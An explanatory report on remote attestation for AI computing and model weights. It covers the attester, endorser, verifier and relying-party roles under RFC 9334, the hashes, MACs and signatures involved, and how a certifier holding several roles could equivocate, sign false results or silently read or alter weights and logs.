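# Who certifies AI computing and model weights, and what the certifier can do unseen

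## How remote attestation works and who takes part

In remote attestation, a computer produces signed evidence about its hardware and software so that someone elsewhere can decide whether to trust it. Network operators can use it to keep machines with outdated software off their networks, and websites can use it to check that a fingerprint reader is genuine. In AI it has two main uses. Developers want to keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model) unreadable on machines that other companies own, and chip makers already sell products for this. Governments may also want proof of how a data centre used its computing power, but this use is mostly still at the proposal stage. In both cases, how far the evidence can be trusted depends on who issues the signatures, who checks them, and what those parties could do without anyone noticing.

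### Weights on other people's machines

On 2 December 2026 Amazon announced that customers could, for the first time, run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the customer supplies the space and power, while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, installs and operates the machines. A bank, for example, can then keep its records in its own building, where Anthropic's weights also sit on hardware that Anthropic does not run. Amazon states that it meets Anthropic's security requirements and that its Nitro v7 hardware provides "Zero Operator Access", meaning that even AWS cannot reach what runs on the chips. KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), a German article on the launch, calls this a promise by AWS and reports finding no independent check of it.

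The bank would presumably like more than a promise, and so would Anthropic. Usually one side has to expose something, because either the customer sends its data to the developer's cloud or the developer hands the model's weights to the customer. NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes this trade-off in a reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' premises, and proposes attestation as a solution. The weights arrive encrypted, and a machine can read them only after a service has checked evidence about that machine. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so this is a vendor's account of its own product, but companies are adopting it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as using the technique to protect model weights on Dell's servers. The concern goes beyond lost revenue, as RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) treats the theft, manipulation and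 misuse of models by sophisticated adversaries as a growing risk to national security.

Governments also want information about these machines. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a mechanism to detect whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they should not. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows for physical audits as well as software, firmware and hardware. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, location signals from the chip, and "company attestations". The last of these appears to mean a statement by the company's people, whereas remote attestation is evidence from a machine. The two are easy to confuse in policy documents. More ambitious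 schemes would also cover what the chips do, for which an outsider otherwise has only the operator's own declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) assumes that agreements on AI computing will need ways to verify how operators use their GPUs, the processors that do most AI work.

All these cases involve the same parties. The developer trained the model and controls its weights. The host owns or operates the machines, and the chip maker built the processors inside them. The verifier checks the evidence. The customer or regulator wants to know what the machines are doing. One company may fill several of these roles. AWS, for example, is the host in the Claude arrangement, and it is also the chip maker where the machines contain its Trainium chips.

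NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes what each party must trust the others to do. The customer and the developer rely on the host to launch the software correctly and keep the machines running, but they do not trust it with the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory. Cryptography cannot stop the host from switching the machine off or cutting its network. The developer defines the approved software but has no access to the customer's stored data or operating logs, and the customer decides what data goes in but never sees the weights.

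### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of the software or data that a machine has loaded, so a few dozen bytes can represent an entire operating system.

The holder of a private key can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag made and checked with one shared secret. It is quicker to compute than a signature, but anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, so it can't serve as proof to outsiders. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device or organisation. Certificates can form a chain in which each key is used to sign the certificate for the next. A nonce is an unpredictable number,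 used only once, that links a response to a particular request.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs inside it. In current data centres it usually takes the form of a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software computer that shares a physical server with others, and the program that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. NVIDIA's GPUs extend the protected area to their own memory and encrypt their links to the processor and to the other GPUs in the system.

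According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, trusted execution environments defend against attackers who control the software around them but are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access. This limit matters a good deal when the host is under suspicion, because a host has physical access by definition.

### Roles and messages

The common vocabulary for remote attestation comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023. It is strictly an informational document, though people often call it a standard. It defines roles and messages and leaves the protocols to others.

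| Role | What it produces | Who usually plays it for AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: signed claims about its own state | The host's machine, including its GPUs |
| Endorser | Endorsements, such as a certificate for a device's signing key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Reference values: the measurements to expect | The chip maker for firmware and drivers, the developer for the software that runs the model |
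| Verifier | Attestation results: signed judgements on evidence | A service of the chip maker or cloud provider, or the relying party itself |
| Relying party | A decision, such as releasing a key or accepting a report | The developer, the customer or the regulator |

Two further roles are the verifier's owner, who writes the policy for judging evidence, and the relying party's owner, who writes the policy for acting on the results. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify these policies, or the reference values, defeats the procedure. Such an attacker does not need to break any signature.

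Some authors use these terms differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of chip-based tools for regulators, uses "attester" for the developer and "verifier" for the regulator. Under RFC 9334, the attester is a machine, and a regulator that merely acts on someone else's judgement is a relying party. A regulator that checks the evidence itself is in a much stronger position than one that reads a signed summary. "Certifier" is a convenient word for any party whose signature others rely on, whether it endorses the device's key or judges the evidence.

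### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to send confidential data to a virtual machine on a host's server, which has an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs. The developer is the relying party, and it wants to know that the machine is genuine and running the agreed software.

Remote attestation begins when the verifier generates an unpredictable value, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine. There it goes into a 64-byte field that Intel's report format reserves for the requester's data. Because nobody could have predicted the nonce, any signature that covers it must have been made after the verifier generated it. The host therefore cannot change its software and then replay evidence recorded before the change.

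Most of the measuring has already happened by then, while the machine was starting up. Each layer of software hashes the next one before running it: permanent boot code measures the bootloader, for instance, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. The hardware folds these hashes into registers that software can extend but cannot overwrite. If a register holds the value R and the next component has the hash m, the new value is

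R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final value, and software that loads later cannot restore the old one.

How much of the system these measurements cover varies by chip, as described in *SoK*, a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025). Intel's TDX records the virtual machine's firmware and initial configuration before launch. After that, four more registers typically record the firmware's settings, the operating system's code, the boot options and events from running applications. On AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, so two machines with different operating systems could report the same value. An add-on called measured direct boot closes much of this gap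 by placing hashes of the operating system's core, its start-up files and its boot options inside the firmware image, so that the launch measurement reflects them too.

The evidence is then signed, which Intel's machines do in two steps. First, the TDX module puts the measurements, the version of the platform's security software and the nonce into a report protected by a MAC. A separate protected program on the same machine, the quoting enclave, then checks the MAC and signs the report with an attestation key. The MAC is enough inside the machine, where both ends can share a secret, but anyone outside needs the signature to check the report. Intel calls the signed report a quote. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for confidential AI on such hardware, describes how the GPU generates its own report, which also contains a nonce, and signs it with its own attestation key.

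A signature from an unknown key doesn't show who made it, so the quote comes with certificates. In Intel's case, another key on the machine certifies the attestation key, and Intel's certificate authority certifies that other key. The verifier already holds Intel's root certificate, follows the chain up to it, and checks whether Intel has revoked any of the certificates. AMD's chain likewise runs from a key on the chip through an intermediate key to a root key. AMD keeps the private half of the root key and uses it to sign the root's own certificate, so no higher authority vouches for AMD. AMD's reports can also be signed with a key derived from a seed that AMD maintains for each cloud provider, which lets the provider move workloads between machines. Eisoldt and colleagues note that a report signed with this key can carry the provider's identifier, whereas the alternative key is specific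 to one chip.

If the signatures are valid, the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. NVIDIA publishes signed reference values, which it calls "golden" measurements, for its own components. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes one service that hosts these values, a second that checks whether the certificate behind them is still valid, and a third that performs the comparison and returns a signed result. Customers can also run the comparison locally. A policy can accept a range of firmware versions, or any of several approved builds, instead of requiring an exact match.

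The outcome is the attestation result, which may be a bare pass or fail or a longer list of findings for the relying party to weigh. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes such a list, including the driver version, whether the nonce in the report matches the one sent, and whether the running measurements match the reference values. The mixed server in this example has two verifiers because, as Intel explains, its own service checks the processor and NVIDIA's checks the GPU. A dishonest host might therefore pair evidence from a sound processor with evidence from a GPU in another machine. Kostal (2026), in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, drafts a format for a single combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so that a relying party can confirm that the parts belong together before it releases any secrets.

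In the last step, the relying party decides whether to trust the machine. By default it treats the machine as unproven. If the result is authentic and satisfies its policy, it sends the data or the decryption key. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, points out that some privilege must depend on the check. Logging results that nobody reads does not improve security.

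All of this describes one moment. The verifier can require that

time of result − time of nonce < threshold

and so reject slow or stale answers. But the machine's state may change just after it signs. The nonce also dates the signature and not the claims underneath it, which may have sat in a register since the machine started weeks ago.

### Passports and background checks

RFC 9334 describes two routes the messages can take. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives an attestation result, and presents that result to the relying party. The relying party doesn't need to see the evidence, just as a border guard can accept a passport without seeing the birth certificate behind it. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result, much as an employer might call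 an applicant's former university.

The passport model is convenient for a host with thousands of customers, because the machine can obtain one result and show it to all of them until it expires. The relying parties only need to trust the verifier's key and don't have to understand each chip's evidence format. However, they see the verifier's conclusion and perhaps none of the evidence behind it. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and normally forwards it unread, but it could keep a copy and have someone else examine the signatures later. The host may dislike sharing the evidence this way, since it can reveal a lot about a machine's configuration, including firmware with known weaknesses.

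The relying party can also run the verifier itself. It then doesn't have to trust an outside verifier's judgement, but it still has to trust the chip maker's endorsement. For those who use an outside verifier, Birkholz and colleagues suggest requiring it to attest to its own state first and accepting its results only if it passes. This would help if malware had compromised the verifier, but it is less clear that it would help if the verifier's owner had written a bad policy, unless the policy is among the things measured.

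### Two kinds of claim

People want attestation to support two kinds of claims. The first is about how someone used computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists some claims of this kind that a regulator might want a developer to demonstrate without revealing the model: that total training compute stayed under a threshold, that a particular safety evaluation ran and gave a particular result, or that a prohibited dataset was not used in training. The second is about who can decrypt a set of weights. RFC 9334 already includes a use case of this kind, in which a manufacturer releases a model, or the key to it, only to devices that pass attestation.

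Remote attestation suits control over model weights fairly well. The developer holds the key needed to decrypt the weights and can require a machine to pass attestation before releasing it. A machine that cannot do so gets no key, so a host gains nothing by leaving a machine out of the scheme.

Claims about computing power are harder to verify because they concern totals over weeks or months and across many machines, while each piece of evidence describes one machine at one time. A host can understate its work by leaving machines out, since a machine that never attests leaves no evidence that it is missing. Confidential computing now works across several GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, named the lack of this as the central limitation, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described encrypted multi-GPU systems by August.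 However, the largest training runs use thousands of chips, and protecting the traffic within one system does not measure a whole data centre's total work.

### What a measurement leaves open

For both kinds of claim, a measurement identifies software but does not show that it is safe. A matching value means the machine loaded exactly the files that produced the reference value, even if those files contain a bug or a back door.

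Attestation can confirm that a workload keeps confidential data safe only if someone has examined the code behind the hash and found that it does not copy or leak the data. Descriptions of the technology sometimes blur this condition. The security company Irregular, introducing a white paper it wrote with Anthropic, states that attestation lets parties confirm that the data is safe and is not copied or leaked. NVIDIA states more bluntly in its threat model that its system does not protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable code for running the model, or an application that logs what customers type.

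The Trusted Computing Group holds that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. It proposes that vendors pay for one thorough audit on which all their customers can rely, or that operators publish the programs they deploy, together with a transparency log, a public record whose past entries no one can change unnoticed. If the verifier refuses software that is missing from the log, an operator who deploys a malicious version cannot hide having done so, although the log does not ensure that anyone reads the code.

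## Issuing and checking by the same party

An attestation usually has three signers. The chip maker (the endorser) signs a certificate for the device's key, the machine (the attester) signs its evidence with that key, and the verifier signs the attestation result. Letting one party both issue and check statements can be harmless or can make the attestation pointless, depending on which of these statements it issues and which it checks.

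### Who checks each signature

The verifier checks the chip maker's certificate against a trust anchor, a key it has stored in advance and accepts without further proof. This shows that the chip maker signed the certificate, but not that the private key matching the certificate exists only inside a genuine chip. For that, the verifier depends on what happened in the factory.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of giving a chip its key. The factory can generate the key elsewhere and copy it onto the chip, in which case anyone who keeps a copy can sign evidence that seems to come from that chip. Or the chip can generate its own key and never release the private half. The factory then has to record the right public half, because an attacker who substitutes their own gets a certificate for a key they control. The certificate would look the same to a verifier in all these cases.

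The verifier also checks the machine's evidence, but only in part. *Sealed Computation* (2019) explains that the outcome of an attestation depends partly on facts that can be checked directly, such as signatures, and partly on trust in the mechanism that generated the evidence. RFC 9334 therefore divides the attester into an attesting environment, which measures and signs, and a target environment, which holds the software being examined. If the target could reach the signing key, it could sign its own evidence. In many cases, the machine's owner must also be unable to extract the key or modify the attesting environment, since either would let the owner write the machine's evidence.

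The relying party checks the verifier's signature on the result but usually not the reasoning behind it, so nobody later in the process is likely to catch a wrong result.

### Shared secrets and public keys

How much power a checker gains depends on the cryptography. With a message authentication code, the sender uses a secret key K to compute a tag T for a message M:

T = MAC(K, M)

The receiver, who also has K, computes MAC(K, M) again and compares the two tags. The most common construction is HMAC, which Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, define as

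T = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here H is a hash function, K₀ is the key adjusted to a standard length, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and opad and ipad are published constants. The key is the only secret in the formula, so anyone who can check the tag on M can also use the formula to compute a valid tag for a different message M′.

Suppose only a machine and a verifier have the key K. If the verifier receives a message with a valid tag that it didn't make itself, the tag must have come from the machine. An outsider can't tell which of the two made the tag. Sönmez Turan and Brandão therefore say that the assurance from a MAC doesn't transfer to third parties, and *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), contains a similar warning.

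With a digital signature, the signer uses the private key sk and everyone else uses the public key pk:

σ = Sign(sk, M)

Verify(pk, M, σ) = valid or invalid

Anyone who knows the public key pk can check a verifier's signature but has no feasible way to forge one. The verifier can therefore give pk to a thousand customers without enabling any of them to forge its signatures.

With public-key signatures, those who check a signature cannot forge one, but a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the message. The keyholder can sign "this machine runs the approved build" just as easily when it is false.

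RFC 9334 allows both methods, and a verifier's trust anchor may be a symmetric key (a shared secret). A list of public keys needs protection against tampering, since an attacker who adds a key can pass off false evidence, but someone who only reads the list gains nothing. For symmetric keys, section 12.4 also requires the store to prevent unauthorised reading, because anyone with a copy of the key can forge evidence. The verifier's operator is presumably authorised to read the key, so this rule does not protect a relying party from a dishonest verifier.

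The chip designer Arm has an evidence format that accepts either signatures or message authentication codes (MACs). Its specification, *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, published by the RFC Editor, recommends against MACs because of the cost of managing the keys and the complexity of the protocols. Anyone relying on an outside verifier has another reason to avoid MACs, which let the verifier forge evidence for a device that never produced any.

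A machine can also send unsigned evidence over a protected connection. Birkholz and colleagues warn that this always creates significant risk, because whoever receives the evidence must vouch for its authenticity and freshness. Even an honest verifier has no signature from the machine to show an auditor afterwards.

### Which roles one party can hold

The table sets out the main combinations.

| Roles held together | Example | Who must trust whom, and for what |
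|---|---|---|
| Verifier and relying party | A developer checks a machine's evidence itself before sending a decryption key | The developer trusts the endorser to certify only genuine chips and the reference value providers to list only sound software. It does not depend on an outside verifier. |
| Endorser and reference value provider | A chip maker certifies its chips' keys and publishes the expected firmware measurements | Verifiers trust the chip maker for the hardware and also for what counts as good firmware. |
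| Attester and verifier | A server checks the evidence of the GPUs inside it and reports a single result | Relying parties trust the checking software on the server, so someone outside has to verify that software. |
| Endorser and verifier | A chip maker runs the service that judges evidence from its own chips | Relying parties trust the chip maker for the hardware and for a correct and honest judgement. |
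| Host in every role | A cloud company designs its own chips, certifies their keys, runs the machines and judges the evidence | Customers trust the host for everything, including reports about its own conduct. |

A relying party that does its own verifying requires no extra trust, because it could deceive only itself with a false result. A developer that accepts bad evidence may lose its own weights, so it has a strong reason to check properly. Even a MAC would be enough here, since the developer doesn't need to convince anyone else. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses this arrangement, with a verifier that both validates the attestations and owns the workload's secrets.

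The main burden of running a verifier is labour. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) observes that academic protocols commonly put the verifier and relying party on one device, whereas industry has shifted towards separate online services because evidence is complicated to judge. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *TrustMee* that Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines as four platforms, because Microsoft's Azure cloud wraps the evidence from each in its own format. The code that reads this evidence must also handle data that an attacker may have written, and it often uses libraries in which similar code has had serious flaws. A small developer might well do this worse than a specialist, even with no reason to cheat.

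The verdict is also of limited use to others. If the developer tells a regulator that a machine passed, the regulator has only the developer's word. But if the developer kept the signed evidence, the regulator can check the chip maker's certificates and compare the measurements itself. Because the developer supplied the nonce, the regulator would still have to establish when the exchange took place.

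A host that verifies its own machines is asking others to believe the result. Its signature proves only that the host issued that result. To offer more, the host has to hand over the evidence, signed with a key that someone else has endorsed and that the host cannot use at will. Customers can then rely on the host's verdict for convenience and still check the evidence whenever they want.

This stops working if the host also made the chips, because the evidence then also traces back to the host. Eisoldt and colleagues excluded one of Amazon's confidential computing services from their review for this reason. Their threat model treats the cloud provider as untrusted, and Amazon is also the hardware vendor for that service.

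*Proof of Cloud* handles a similar overlap by treating the provider as two parties. It assumes that the hardware provider won't physically tamper with the servers and will correctly issue certificates for their security chips, but that the provider's software may leak secrets or send false messages. This split makes sense when the threat is an intruder, or an administrator who controls the software but can't enter the building, but it is less convincing when the threat is a decision by the company's management, which controls both the hardware and the software.

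### When chip makers and machines judge themselves

A chip maker that endorses keys and also supplies reference values can let bad firmware through by certifying a key that is not in a genuine chip or by listing the measurement of a malicious firmware build as acceptable. RFC 9334 allows endorsements and reference values to be sent in the same message.

Outsiders who have the source code can check a reference value by compiling the code, hashing the result and comparing the hash with the published value. Eisoldt and colleagues found that only one of the three large cloud providers they studied used open-source firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so customers of the other two had to trust the provider's value. Outsiders can't check a private key this way, so they have to trust the endorsement even when all the code is public.

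A dishonest chip maker that acts as the endorser can deceive a verifier even without running it. It can generate a key pair, certify the public key as belonging to a chip, and sign whatever evidence it likes. The verifier would find a valid certificate chain and matching measurements. Running the verifier makes the deception easier, because the chip maker can sign a false result without inventing evidence. An independent verifier would at least have received the invented evidence, and could later compare its certificate with a list of chips the host had bought.

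Separating the issuer from the checker is probably more useful against ordinary mistakes and conflicts of interest. A chip maker may be slow to reject firmware with a known flaw if that would make thousands of its customers' machines fail verification, but an outside verifier can set a stricter policy.

But an outside verifier may be less independent than it looks. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues say that chip vendors such as Intel currently supply libraries containing the checking logic, although other projects sometimes write them. Two organisations may then vouch for results from one organisation's code, and both would miss the same bug.

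A machine can sensibly both attest and verify, provided that it judges something other than itself. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large network router made of several cards, only one of which can reach the outside verifier. This main card collects evidence from the others and may judge it locally. It then sends the results to the outside verifier, along with evidence about itself, and the outside verifier acts as the relying party for those results. A server with several GPUs could use the same design. The outside verifier has to check the software that judged the GPUs, since compromised software could approve all of them. For the same reason, the main card's approval would be worthless if it judged only itself.

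All these arrangements comply with RFC 9334. Section 6 permits one entity to hold several roles, and an earlier passage calls the possible combinations arbitrary. In section 12.2, Birkholz and colleagues ask implementers to evaluate whether the security properties assumed for each role still hold when the roles are combined, and whether combining them creates new risks. They suggest that isolating the attesting environment from the target environment can help, but leave out the details because these depend on the design and its use. A vendor can therefore follow the architecture while filling every role itself, so a buyer has to ask separately who holds each role.

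Combining roles can also leave an auditor with less evidence. Messages between two organisations normally travel over a network and carry signatures. When one entity holds both roles, RFC 9334 allows a message between them to be just a function call, in which one part of a program passes data to another. Unless the operator chooses to keep a record, there may be nothing left to inspect.

### Verifying the verifier

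Birkholz and colleagues suggest requiring the verifier to attest to its own state first, but someone must then check that attestation. Call the relying party A and the verifier B. During this check, B is the attester and A is both verifier and relying party, so A must do some of the work it relies on B to do. If A asks a third party, C, to check B instead, A needs a reason to trust C.

The arrangement can still be worthwhile, because B may check dozens of kinds of machine while A has to understand only the kind B runs on. A may also be able to check B once a day and use its results all day.

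The regress arises in practice because A also needs a reference value for B's software. Microsoft runs its verification service in a trusted execution environment, and the service's certificate contains evidence that customers can examine. But Eisoldt and colleagues found that, because the service's code is closed, customers could compare its measurement only with a value that Microsoft supplies. A match could help rule out an intruder who had replaced the software without also changing the published value. The comparison would not reveal a deliberate change by Microsoft, which could publish a new value to match.

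Sadri Sinaki and colleagues try to make the checking code visible to the relying party. They write that relying parties currently trust, implicitly, whichever plug-ins the verifier's operator has installed. In their system, the machine's evidence comes with a small program for checking it, or a reference to one. The verifier hashes this program and runs it in a sandbox, which limits what a faulty or malicious program can do to the rest of the verifier. The verifier then applies its policy and signs a result that includes the program's hash and, when available, the public key of the program's signer.

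The machine being checked chooses the program that checks it. A dishonest machine could supply a program that approves everything, but its hash would differ from that of the approved program, so a relying party that checks the hash would reject the result. The researchers built checking programs for three kinds of Intel and AMD hardware and for two kinds of software evidence that existing verifiers did not support. For AMD's confidential virtual machines, the extra delay was under 3 milliseconds when the verifier's host accelerated the cryptography.

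This leaves the checking logic to the relying party's own policy, but the relying party must still trust the verifier. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the verifier's host, and the operator keeps the key that signs the results. A dishonest operator could copy the approved hash into a result without running the program. Putting the signing key in a trusted execution environment would make this harder, but someone would then have to verify that environment.

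The regress stops where someone accepts a component or a key without further evidence. On the device, this is the root of trust, which the manufacturer has to vouch for because the machine produces no evidence about it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar recursion in the factory, where the keys that protect the delivery of attestation keys must themselves have arrived securely. Manufacturers usually end it with a mixture of cryptography and physical security, which in some factories means locked doors and limited access. For the relying party, the regress ends at the trust anchor, which someone must have installed by a route that did not depend on the attestation.

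A verifier can store the keys of particular machines instead of trusting every device that a manufacturer might certify. An organisation with many machines can run its own endorser, which certifies only the devices that it owns. Birkholz and colleagues recommend limiting trust in these ways where someone with physical possession of a device could attack it, since a company may reasonably trust machines on its own premises more than someone else's. The verifier must still establish at the outset that each key belongs to a sound device, by asking an endorser or by analysing the device's security.

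For AI hardware, the protection from that private endorser depends on who runs it. If the developer runs it and lists only servers its staff have inspected, the developer gains some protection against a tampered server elsewhere. If the host runs it for its own machines and the developer relies on nothing else, the developer still has to trust the host's claims about them.

### Different answers for different customers

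A certifier can also deceive by giving different parties different answers. Equivocation means making conflicting signed statements to different parties.

Suppose a bank and a hospital rent space on the same server, and the server's host also runs the verifier. The server has old firmware with a known flaw. The bank refuses to use that version, but the hospital still allows it. On the same afternoon, the verifier signs a result for the bank that lists the new firmware and a result for the hospital that lists the old one. Both signatures are valid and both results satisfy the customers' policies, so neither customer sees anything wrong in its own result.

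The verifier could have told both customers that the firmware was new, but the hospital would notice the lie if it also examined the evidence itself. Equivocation lets a certifier lie to those who can't check its claims while telling the truth to those who can.

If the bank and the hospital compare their results, they find the contradiction, and the verifier's signatures show that the same key signed both. If the verifier had instead shared a secret key with each customer and protected the results with MACs, it could claim that one of the customers had forged its copy, and an outsider could not tell whether that was true.

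Customers can usefully compare results only if each result identifies the machine, the time and the policy, and preferably includes the measurements. Without these details, a "pass" for the bank and a "fail" for the hospital would prove little, since an honest certifier could issue both if the customers asked for different policies or the machine was updated between checks. Comparing hashes of the whole evidence may not work, because each customer's nonce makes its evidence different even when the machine's state is the same.

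The route of the messages also affects how easy it is to equivocate. When a customer sends evidence directly to the verifier, the verifier may know who is asking and can tailor the answer. If the machine instead collects one result to show to everyone, the verifier may not know who will read it. The host could still collect two results and choose which to show, so this second route offers little protection when the host and the verifier are the same company.

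Endorsers and reference value providers can equivocate too. A firmware supplier might sign one list of acceptable measurements for most verifiers and, for a single target, another list with an extra entry that allows a modified build. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, note that verifiable data structures, which let outsiders check the consistency of a set of records, have already addressed equivocation over digital certificates.

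An earlier draft, the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024), defines non-equivocation to mean that a public log's operator cannot show relying parties different versions of the log concerning the same item. If the bank accepted only results that appeared in such a log, it could discover what the verifier had told the hospital without knowing that the hospital was a customer. The log would not expose a verifier that told every customer the same falsehood.

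## Whether a certifier can secretly read or alter what it certifies

The ability to sign a false statement is separate from the ability to read or change the weights, data or logs it describes, and a party can have either one without the other. A chip maker's verification service can sign a false result about a remote server without being able to read or change anything on it. A technician with access to the server's disks can replace a file there, but can't produce a valid statement about the new file without a signing key.

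Secrecy makes either power worrying. An act is silent if it leaves no other party with evidence that would reveal it. If a certifier changes a file while a customer still has a usable hash of the old one, the change is not silent, even if the customer never checks.

### Altering the object

The argument that a certifier can change an object without anyone finding out has four premises:

1. The certifier holds the key that signs statements about the object.
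2. It alone decides whether the object is acceptable.
3. It can change or replace the object.
4. Nobody else has an independent copy of the object or a hash of it.

Suppose the original object is x and the certifier has signed its hash, H(x). The certifier now replaces x with x′ and signs again:

σ′ = Sign(sk, H(x′))

Anyone who receives the changed object x′ and its signature σ′ finds a matching hash and a valid signature. To discover the change, they would need the original x or its hash H(x), which only the certifier has. If all four premises hold, the certifier can therefore certify a changed object without being detected.

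The argument fails if any premise is false. A party without the signing key has only the old signature, which doesn't match x′, and can't feasibly find a different object with the same hash. If a developer checks the chip's signed evidence directly, the certifier's approval is no longer decisive. If the certifier can't access the object, it can only lie about it, although a lie may be enough if it persuades someone to hand the object over.

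### Hashes, commitments and signed lies

The premise about copies is the easiest to defeat, because a typical hash is only 32 bytes long and any customer can keep one. But a hash is useful only if the customer can compare it with the object now in use. A customer who receives a model as files can hash them, but one who rents a model on a host's servers sees only its answers. If the renter asks for the current hash, the host can hash the original files and go on running changed ones. The renter needs a hash from a source that the host doesn't control, such as a chip that measures what the machine loads.

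Logs are harder to protect than weights because they are supposed to change. A hash of Monday's log will show on Friday whether anyone has rewritten Monday's entries, but it won't show whether the host left out an event or recorded one falsely.

A customer that detects a change may still fail to convince a court or regulator, because it could have made up the hash in its own files. If the certifier signed the original hash, the customer can show two conflicting signed statements, as with equivocation. Each statement should identify the version it replaces, so that the certifier can't call the change an ordinary update.

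A public commitment goes further. Before anyone has a reason to cheat, the owner of x picks a random value r and publishes

c = H(r ‖ x)

The owner can later reveal r and x, and anyone can check them against c, including people who weren't customers at the time. Nobody can feasibly find a different object that matches c. The random value r stops outsiders from testing guesses about x. However, the commitment fixes x as it was on the day of publication, so it doesn't protect against earlier changes. If x is a secret set of weights, the public can't check it this way without seeing the weights, so someone with access has to make the comparison.

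Signing a false statement is also risky for the certifier. The customer who receives σ′ has a permanent record that the certifier's key signed H(x′). This record proves nothing alone, but if the original surfaces years later, through an old backup or an employee's leak, the two together show that the certifier vouched for the wrong object. The certifier could still say that someone stole its key or that it made a mistake. The risk of exposure probably deters a company that has thousands of customers to lose, but it may do less to deter one that is acting on a government's secret order or expects to gain a great deal from a single lie.

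Given these objections, the argument is strongest for objects that only one party has ever held, such as logs that a host writes about its own machines. It is weaker for model weights that a developer sends to a host, because the developer normally keeps the originals. But if the developer is the certifier, the argument is strong again for its customers, who have no original to compare.

### Reading the object

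The argument about reading comes out differently:

1. To sign or check a statement about a file's identity, a certifier needs only the file's hash.
2. If the owner has encrypted the file, anyone can compute that hash from the encrypted version, which reveals nothing about the content without the decryption key, except roughly how long it is.
3. Taking on more certifying roles gives a party more signing keys but no decryption key.

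In symbols, the owner encrypts x with a key k, and the certifier signs the hash of the result:

c = Enc(k, x)

σ = Sign(sk, H(c))

The signing key sk is unrelated to k, so even a party that endorses the device's key, supplies the reference values and runs the verifier can't decrypt c through those roles alone.

The hash is of the encrypted file, which matters because a hash of unencrypted data can reveal the contents. If an unencrypted medical record has only a few possible values, the certifier can hash each one and see which matches. Nobody could guess a large model's weights this way, but a hash of the unencrypted weights would confirm whether a leaked copy was genuine.

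A certifier needs more than the power to certify a file to read it. It can read the file if it has an unencrypted copy or the decryption key. It can also read a model's weights if it operates the ordinary server that runs the model, because the weights must be decrypted while the processor works on them and the operator can read the server's memory. In some systems, the certifier's approval also determines who gets the key. If a developer sends its decryption key to any machine the certifier approves, a dishonest certifier can approve a machine it controls and use the key to read the weights.

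The verifier can read the evidence, which would not normally include the weights. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the evidence may include personal information, so the attester has to trust the verifier not to pass it to unauthorised parties, and may ask the verifier to prove its identity first.

Reading is also harder to detect than altering. Copying a file doesn't change it, so the file still matches any saved hash or public commitment. The owner may learn of the theft only if the copy appears somewhere else.

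### A notary and a sealed envelope

Suppose a client writes a letter in cipher, seals it in an envelope and takes it to a notary, who signs a certificate that the envelope existed on that date. Only someone with the cipher key can read the letter or write a new one that deciphers properly. The notary's powers depend on who has the key and who has the letter.

| Who has the cipher key | Who has the letter | Can the notary read it? | Can the notary change it silently? |
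|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Client | No | No, though the notary can put a false date on the certificate |
| Client | Notary has the only copy | No | It can't write a new letter, but it could substitute an older one from the same client |
| Client and notary | Each has a copy | Yes, silently | No, because the client can compare the copies |
| Client and notary | Notary has the only copy | Yes, silently | Yes |

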